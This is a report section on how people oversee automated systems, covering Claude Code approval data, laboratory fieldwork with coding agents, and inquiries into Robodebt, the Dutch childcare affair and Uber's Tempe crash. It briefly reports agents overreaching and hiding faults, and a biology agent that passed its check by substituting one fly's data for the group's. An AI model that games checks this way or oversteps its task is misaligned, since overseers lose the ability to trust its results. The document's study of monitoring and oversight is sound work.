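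Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product. From 14 August, an automated reviewer replaced most permission requests by default for individual and team subscribers, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic also cited a staged test in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, far below the 60% of overreach that people stopped in Yan's experiment when they approved each action.

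The company's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. But these are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose each group had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 250 automated ones. Six harmful sessions among those flagged in each group would give 6% and 2.4%, even though both arrangements had let through the same number. Users also chose their arrangement, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

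### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

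Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This may well be right, but interruptions could increase even if people paid no more attention than before. Users who have turned off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead. People who dislike the agent also tend to stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

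Users interrupted mostly for practical reasons. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Interrupting an agent because it is slow shows that the user is paying attention, but it doesn't prevent harm.

Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of them. The share was 87% for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People therefore seem to be involved less often when the agent's work is harder to judge, though some may review the results later, in parts of the customer's system that Anthropic can't see.

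The agent can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. An agent that could detect its own uncertainty would solve part of the overseer's problem, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

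Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. This division fits with users rejecting many more plans than commands. It also leaves a gap in oversight, since the overreach and hidden faults in the experiments mostly concerned how the agent did its work.

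### Anthropic's own staff

In October 2026, Nathan Wilmers and three colleagues published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's workforce that combined records of AI use with calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. People didn't necessarily spend all this time reviewing, since an agent's user may be reading its work carefully, answering another agent or taking a break.

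The study also measured "meta-work", which Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes as setting up, directing and supervising AI systems. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Because this is a share of sessions, it doesn't show how much working time staff spend managing agents. The measure also combines writing instructions with checking results, so it could rise even in an office that neglects checking.

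The amount of text is also a problem. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports the study's estimates of how long a person reading 250 words a minute would need to read everything her agents produce in a week.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
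| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of it. She needn't read it all, because much of what an agent writes along the way doesn't matter once the program works. But she has to choose what to read, and the agents were little help. One engineer compared them to children who ask for a juice box as urgently as they would report a cut finger. Some staff had built an agent to sort the other agents' requests, which saves attention but adds another system to oversee.

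Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that Wilmers and colleagues found no difference between human and agent code on several signs that someone later had to correct or delete it. They acknowledge that these signs don't capture every aspect of quality. A fault that nobody has found, like the missing refunds in the programming experiment, wouldn't show up in these measures.

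Anthropic is studying its own product in all this work, and some of the results support its commercial interests. If a company wants customers to let agents run for longer, it benefits from showing that people approve nearly everything and slow the agents down. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and no outsider has comparable records. Diario TI notes that the researchers don't consider an AI laboratory a typical employer. A benefit office's caseworkers would probably know less about the agent and have less freedom to change how it works.

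### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Usage records show that a person clicked, but not what she was looking for. To find out, Passi and Singh spent time with people who check agents closely for *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. At one field site, a computational biology laboratory, biologists and computer scientists were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Passi and Singh also interviewed people who build and use agents. The laboratory's tasks were tests with known answers, so the fieldwork shows how experts examine an agent's work when that is their job. Staff who use an agent to finish something else may look much less closely.

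The researchers describe three practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it beforehand through instructions and limits.

The case for auditing came from an experiment on fruit flies. The agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly with plenty of data to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

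A benefit office could easily be misled in the same way. If its agent calculated income from only the latest payslip, it would be right about every tenant whose pay never changes. An auditor who compared a sample of decisions with the correct ones might find no errors if few tenants in the sample had irregular pay. She would learn more by checking how the agent calculated income.

Reviewing an agent's steps is laborious. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling over 7,000 words, to find out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. Like Baum and colleagues, they warn against relying instead on the agent's own account of what it did.

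In the monitoring example, the agent had to label each moment by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these alternately, so if one line didn't rise as the other fell, something had gone wrong before the labelling started. He could check this in seconds without reading any of the agent's code.

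But a plot can look right even when the data behind it are wrong. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moved data between them could shift every label by one video frame. The program would still run, and the graph would look normal. Passi and Singh conclude that builders should show overseers the few cues that matter for the task instead of everything the agent does. Choosing those cues takes someone who knows how a fly walks, as Ryo does.

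The laboratory debated how much to tell the agent when steering it. A detailed prompt, with intermediate steps and helper programs, produced slightly better results than a short prompt that left the agent to choose its own method. The detailed prompt also made the agent more expensive to run, although Ryo had expected the short prompt to produce more output. The supervisor also worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution", with the scientists doing the reasoning and crediting the agent with it. People who only need correct decisions needn't share that worry, but somebody would still have to know the method well enough to write it down, and an agent is less useful if its user must foresee every step. Baum and colleagues' normative agenda has the same drawback.

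Passi and Singh argue that overseers need knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a clear enough view of its actions, control over how it works, and the ability to intervene in time. In their experience, builders provide the last of these most readily, because a pause button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The list resembles Sterz and colleagues' conditions but omits the overseer's self-control and intentions, perhaps because the scientists already cared about getting the method right. Those conditions might matter more for a caseworker who has to sign ninety refusals.

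### Child-welfare screeners who caught a faulty score

Public services have longer records of oversight. In August 2016, Allegheny County began using a risk score to screen calls to its child-abuse hotline. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the risk that the child will later be removed from home. If the score was very high, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some of the information behind the score, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores shown with what they should have been. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

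This is some of the best evidence that people can oversee an algorithm at work. The fault was accidental, and the screeners were experienced staff deciding about actual families. The researchers could compare right and wrong scores, which most observers of ordinary work can't do. They couldn't show that children were safer as a result, and a fault that produces scores at odds with the rest of the file may be easier to notice than a subtle bias.

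Later research suggests that the screeners were drawing on details from the call that the model didn't have. Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed screeners, who described using these details. The screeners also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the score. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

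The county introduced a revised model in 2018. It was still using the tool in early 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

### Spanish risk ratings that staff rarely changed

Spanish police have used a tool called VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk rating that influences how much protection the woman gets. Officers could raise the rating if they thought it was too low. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers left the rating unchanged in 95% of cases, and argued that the system was in practice making the decision.

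Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending, and the results can influence parole decisions. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool in only about 3% of cases.

Spain's Interior Ministry replaced VioGén with a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025 and dropped the lowest of the five risk ratings. Catalonia was still using RisCanvi when Eticas published an audit of it in 2024. The figures of 95% and 3% describe an earlier period and may no longer hold.

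The American screeners were probably better placed than the Spanish staff to question the algorithm, partly because they had other sources of information. A screener in Allegheny County had listened to the caller and could look through the family's records, while the algorithm worked from administrative data. A Spanish officer had supplied the answers from which VioGén calculated its rating, so she may have had less independent information with which to question it. Organisational pressure probably mattered too, because an officer who departs from the rating has to defend her own judgement if the woman is later killed, while one who accepts it can say she followed the system.

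In Allegheny County, researchers knew which scores were wrong, but in Spain they knew only how often staff changed a rating, and some of the ratings staff left unchanged were surely right. The count may also miss some of the staff's influence. A psychologist who thinks RisCanvi will overstate a prisoner's risk could answer a borderline question more favourably, so that the system gives a rating she agrees with. She would have changed the outcome, but nobody would record an override.

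### One reader or two in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial is a much better test of a complete oversight arrangement. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there, which takes a lot of scarce specialist time. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

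In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported that radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count an increase of less than 20% as no worse, so the new arrangement passed.

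The share of all cancers that screening caught can be calculated from the same trial:

share caught = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI this was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Without AI it was 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%.

In this setting, an organisation could cut human review by almost half and probably lose nothing, because it kept the second reader for the examinations most likely to show cancer. Turan's simulation suggested that this kind of allocation could work, and this trial tested it with real patients. But because the trial tested the whole package, it can't separate the effect of sending some images to only one reader from the effect of the marks on the screen. The radiologists were also mostly experienced, and they never stopped reading mammograms themselves.

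Other organisations should be careful about copying hospitals that give less attention to scans with low AI risk scores. A hospital learns within a couple of years about most cancers that its radiologists missed, so it can check whether the low scores are reliable. A benefit office may never hear from the tenants it wrongly refused. Before giving less attention to refusals rated low-risk, it would have to audit enough of them to know that they were in fact low-risk.

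### When practice disappears

The radiologists in MASAI kept looking at every image. In other jobs, AI takes over part of the practice that overseers rely on to keep their skills. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* asks when a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years would lose her sense of what a contract is missing. Bainbridge raised the same worry about plant operators, but for a long time there was little direct evidence of such skill loss with modern AI.

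In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish colonoscopy centres where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

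Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this would be a striking loss of skill in a short time. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or never use it, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations (with and without AI), compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have used AI.

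The detection rate with AI also supports this objection. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually helps doctors find more, so something else probably lowered detection in those months, such as the workload or a different mix of patients. Some of the fall may still be due to AI. Doctors who had got used to the highlights could have searched less actively on days without them, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill. A longer trial with a comparison group that never used AI could distinguish between these explanations.

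People who never acquire the skill may be a greater problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires at Anthropic. Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. One company's hiring can't show that this is happening generally, and employers may find other ways to train people.

### What organisations report about themselves

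Surveys cover more organisations than fieldwork can, but they depend on what managers know and choose to report. In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Of the firms that answered, 84% had someone accountable for their approach to AI. The firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

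The 2% figure offers little reassurance, because Spain's VioGén was not fully autonomous either. A survey can record that a person has a role in the decision, but the manager who fills it in may not know how often that person looks at the evidence. There is reason to doubt that firms always know, since 46% in the same survey said they only partly understood the AI they used. The survey also predates the widespread use of AI agents in firms.

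### Reading an override rate

Users of Claude Code refuse 3% of permission requests, and Catalan prison staff disagreed with about 3% of risk ratings. It would be easy to treat either figure as proof that nobody is paying attention, or as proof that the system is nearly always right. A simple formula shows why it can't be proof of either:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and f is the share of correct outputs that she mistakenly overrides. An organisation that knows only the override rate cannot work out all three values. The table shows two invented benefit offices, each with 1,000 drafts and an override rate of 3%.

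| | Good agent, careful caseworkers | Poor agent, inattentive caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 18 | 25 |
| Correct drafts overridden | 12 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong drafts that go out | 2 | 175 |

A change in the override rate can also mislead. Caseworkers will override the agent less if it improves, even if they are as careful as before, but also if they get tired. A manager who sees the rate fall from 6% to 3% could be seeing the effect of either. If she assumes the agent has improved, she may cut the time for review when tired caseworkers need more of it.

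To interpret the override rate, the office has to find out whether caseworkers are overriding the drafts that are wrong. Seeding errors is the most direct way, but the office can also study accidental errors, as the researchers in Allegheny County did. Suppose its technical staff discover that a faulty update made the agent misread some payslips for a week in May. They will recalculate those claims anyway to put things right for the tenants, and they can then compare how often caseworkers overrode the faulty drafts with how often they overrode sound ones from the same week. If the two rates are about the same, the caseworkers weren't detecting the fault, however many drafts they overrode.

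## Inquiries into failed oversight of automated systems

Official inquiries into harm done by automated systems can often establish who knew about a fault, when they knew and what they did next. With those facts, we can ask whether oversight failed because people lacked information, did not recognize the problem, or lacked the authority or time to act.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its computer system applied a fixed rule that anyone could have checked by hand, and used no machine learning.

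Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The scheme used annual earnings from the tax office. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the system spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported. If the average was higher, she had to prove that she hadn't under-reported. If she couldn't, the government demanded repayment.

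Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while she claims. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), her apparent debt is 13 × A$200, or A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

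Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into mismatches like this and could ask the employer for payslips, but they could handle only a small share of the cases. The new proposal was for 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion, which was possible only if officers stopped examining each case. Only the person who received the letter was then left to check the calculation. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, so she might need payslips from an employer that had since closed.

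### What officials knew before the scheme began

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In 2014, Social Services obtained legal advice that using averages to calculate entitlements might not comply with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes the concern of an assistant director at Human Services that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. A director agreed with her but felt time pressure to push it forward.

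In March 2015, a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services by saying the scheme would not use averaging. It also blamed a rushed timetable, and found that the branch developing the scheme knew very little about social security law and hadn't properly involved the department's lawyers.

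The committee was a weak check on Robodebt, which was one of 51 proposals in the social services budget alone. Ministers could refuse the proposal, but they relied on officials to tell them whether it needed new legislation, so they had little chance of recognising a problem that officials had not mentioned.

### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the debts were often wrong and that averaging might be unlawful. In January 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began an investigation.

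The departments did not give the Ombudsman's office everything it needed. The New Daily (2023) reported that one of the office's senior officials first saw emails about the scheme's possible illegality when lawyers showed them to her at a public hearing. Social Services gave the office the 2014 advice, but combined it with a new opinion from 2017 and said the scheme had changed since 2014. A later public inquiry found this explanation false. The department also withheld the instructions for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers had considered much the same scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

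The missing documents only partly explain the Ombudsman's failure, because Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, had doubts about the legal advice even without them. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), his office's draft report raised the question of legality, but the final version left it out. Glenn later said that he should have referred the matter to a tribunal.

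The Ombudsman published the report in April 2017, and Human Services resumed the scheme, which it had paused in January. The Canberra Times quotes the public inquiry's conclusion that the investigation "did more harm than good", because it gave the scheme's supporters an answer to their critics. An overseer who isn't sure that a system is lawful can do damage by publishing a report that seems to approve it.

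People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-tier tribunal decisions against averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't routinely publish first-tier social security decisions. The department could accept a defeat without appealing and keep using the same method on everyone else.

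In 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. Lawyers Weekly reports that the firm never finalised the advice and that the department's secretary said she first heard of it in November 2019.

The scheme ended after two recipients, helped by Victoria Legal Aid, took the government to the Federal Court, which could rule on the method itself. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging didn't comply with the law. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November, almost five years after the first legal warning.

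### The Royal Commission and its consequences

By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected more than A$750 million. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes a Melbourne mother who lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, despite having agreed to a payment plan, and then couldn't afford medical care for her daughter. Mothers of young people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices also gave evidence to the inquiry.

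In 2020, the government reduced the debts to zero and settled a class action. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It found the scheme unfair as well as unlawful. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them aimed at the failures described above. It said that new budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law, and that ministers should receive any legal advice on that question. Officials should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. The Commission also recommended that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-tier decisions. It asked the government to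 consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. By February 2026, the government said it had carried out the main recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman.

Holding individuals to account took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate. The inspector who oversees the anti-corruption commission found that its head had mismanaged a conflict of interest, so the commission had the decision reconsidered and then investigated. In March 2026, it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It didn't refer the two for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence and couldn't use key admissions from its investigation in a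 criminal court.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to help decide which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and those with the highest scores went to a caseworker.

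One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

The caseworker could see that the model had rated an application high-risk, but not why. The reason could have been an implausible number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality. Without knowing the reason, she couldn't focus on the suspicious detail, and she may well have treated the score itself as grounds for suspicion. She also couldn't tell from her own files that the model was picking out foreigners.

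Officials and judges read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs was entitled to nothing. A mother who had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it if the caseworker found that she couldn't account for €500 of her own contribution. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her an ordinary payment plan.

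The model caused only part of the harm. Fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated every parent who used them as a suspect. In 2014, they stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. A better model would not have helped those parents. Even a caseworker who knew why an application had scored highly would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule.

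### Five years of warnings in the Netherlands

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents in the Eindhoven case, began challenging the tax authority in 2014. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist inside the authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her managers didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 and also recommended compensation. He had enough information and recognised the injustice, but the government could ignore his recommendation, and the parents got no compensation for two years.

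The courts had the authority to stop officials from applying the all-or-nothing reading of the law, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that reading until October 2019. It then decided that the law allowed officials to demand proportionate repayments. The relevant law had not changed, so the court could have decided this earlier. Some lower-court judges had thought the outcomes too harsh but followed the Council of State. The tax authority had also left relevant documents out of some of the files it gave to parents and judges.

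Members of parliament had helped to cause the problem by passing a strict law and demanding tougher action after a benefit-fraud scandal in 2013. When two of them, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, began asking detailed questions, ministers gave parliament incomplete and sometimes incorrect answers. From late 2018, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published much of the missing information.

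In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. That month, prosecutors decided not to bring a criminal case over the tax authority's conduct.

The state has since promised at least €30,000 to each of the tens of thousands of parents it recognises as victims. Officials can now take hardship into account, government bodies list algorithms in a public register, and AP has a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. Successive governments have postponed a plan to pay childcare providers directly, which would spare parents the risk of having to repay large sums. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that the same thing could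 happen again.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, timed the events almost to the hundredth of a second. The times in the table come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

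| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| 1.2 | The software registers that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software begins to slow the car gradually |
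| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The operator had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times. On this trip, she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

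The software couldn't predict Herzberg's path, because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions. The designers had also made it wait a second in an emergency, so that it wouldn't brake hard at false alarms and the operator could take over. But the alert sounded only after that second had passed, too late to give the operator a useful warning.

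The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because its radar and the radar of Uber's self-driving system interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre reached a similar conclusion with a real car and a dummy.

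### Who could have prevented the crash

Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017. It removed the second person after introducing a tablet that made recording events easier, and could then run more cars. But the second person had also helped monitor the road, and would probably have noticed if the driver was watching television.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers caught 18 operators breaking the company's rule on phone use. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance. The testing unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, though he or she lacked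 experience in safety management.

The technology news site The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing unit, had emailed executives a few days before the crash to warn them about frequent accidents and poorly trained operators.

State governments could also have intervened. California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016 because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, which required no application for tests with a person in the car. The operator's presence therefore exempted Uber from the main outside check on whether she could do the job. The federal road safety agency invited companies to submit safety assessments but didn't require them or evaluate the ones it received.

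The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person charged. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

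Even so, she only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone. Unlike a caseworker who never sees the payslips, she could have seen Herzberg if she had been looking. But someone left to monitor automation alone at night was likely to stop looking, as Bainbridge's argument implies.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had restored the second operator, installed cameras that detected inattention in real time, set up a safety department and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes did not depend on new research. Uber sold the unit in December 2020, before it had finished the safety management system that the NTSB recommended.

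### Where correction came from

Several overseers in these cases could have reduced or stopped the harm, but each lacked at least one thing they needed.

| Potential overseer | What they knew | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Australian cabinet committee, 2015 | A proposal that left out averaging | Information |
| Australian Ombudsman, 2017 | Complaints, and part of the legal record | Information, and willingness to act on doubts |
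| Australian tribunal, from 2017 | That averaging had produced invalid debts | Authority over the whole scheme |
| Dutch caseworkers, from 2013 | A high risk score without reasons | Information, and authority to be lenient |
| Dutch Ombudsman, 2017 | How the tax authority had treated parents in Eindhoven | Authority to order compensation |
| Council of State, until 2019 | What the strict rule cost the parents who appealed | Recognition that the law allowed another reading |
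| Uber's operator, 2018 | Nothing until about a second before impact | Recognition, and then time |
| Uber's managers, 2017–18 | That some operators used phones | Willingness to check the rest |
| Arizona, 2018 | Little, because it required no application | Information |

In Australia and the Netherlands, correction came mainly from people the systems had harmed and from the lawyers, journalists and politicians who took up their cases. An Australian who had kept her payslips could see that her debt was wrong without knowing anything about the software, and she had a strong reason to keep fighting it. But she had no authority, so it took years for the problem to reach someone who could stop the whole practice.

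The appointed overseers mostly relied on the organisation they were checking for information. The Australian Ombudsman received a misleading account, and Dutch judges received incomplete files. Courts and tribunals in both countries also heard appeals one at a time, which made a faulty policy look like a series of individual disputes. The longer a scheme ran, the more it cost to admit the error, because accepting one claimant's argument could mean refunding hundreds of thousands of others.

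In all three cases, insiders had recognised serious problems, in Australia before the scheme began and in Arizona before the crash. They needed a way to reach someone who could act and who hadn't promised the savings or set the testing schedule. Better training in spotting errors would have done little to help them.

In Tempe, the problem was corrected only after someone died. Nobody outside the car could have complained that the operator was watching her phone, so Uber needed to check for dangerous behaviour itself, and it already had the videos it needed to do so. Oversight that relies on complaints is particularly unsuitable when the first serious error may kill someone.

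### Hindsight and the disasters that didn't happen

Because inquiries start from disasters, they can't show how risky a particular mistake usually is. In a hypothetical set of 200 government automation projects, managers ignore a lawyer's written doubts in 50, and three of those 50 end in disaster. Investigators examining those three would find ignored legal advice in each, even though the other 47 avoided disaster. To find out how much riskier it is to ignore the lawyers, they would also need to know how many of the remaining 150 projects ended in disaster.

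Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and a search that large will probably find someone who predicted the problem. Officials also receive warnings that turn out to be wrong. These difficulties are a better excuse for a minister with dozens of proposals to read than for an official who had the legal advice in front of her.

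Good investigators try to correct for hindsight. To judge when a careful driver would have seen Herzberg, the NTSB allowed for the curve in the road, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane, and observed the site at night to check how visible a pedestrian was. It didn't assume that the driver would have seen her as soon as the software detected her.

Two inquiries can disagree about the same events even when both have compulsory powers. The Royal Commission suggested that Morrison had wanted the scheme to go ahead without new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his evidence that he had never said so, and the officials it asked agreed with him. The disagreement matters for reform because the problem to fix depends on whether a minister pressured officials or was misled by them.

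Inquiries also don't cover the failures that overseers prevented. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County resisted faulty risk scores, but this did not prompt an inquiry like a royal commission. After the Tempe crash, Pennsylvania began reviewing companies' plans for testing self-driving cars and asked all six applicants for more information before approving them. Some of those questions may have prevented a crash, which would leave the NTSB with nothing to investigate.

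## Boards, auditors and evaluators at frontier AI developers

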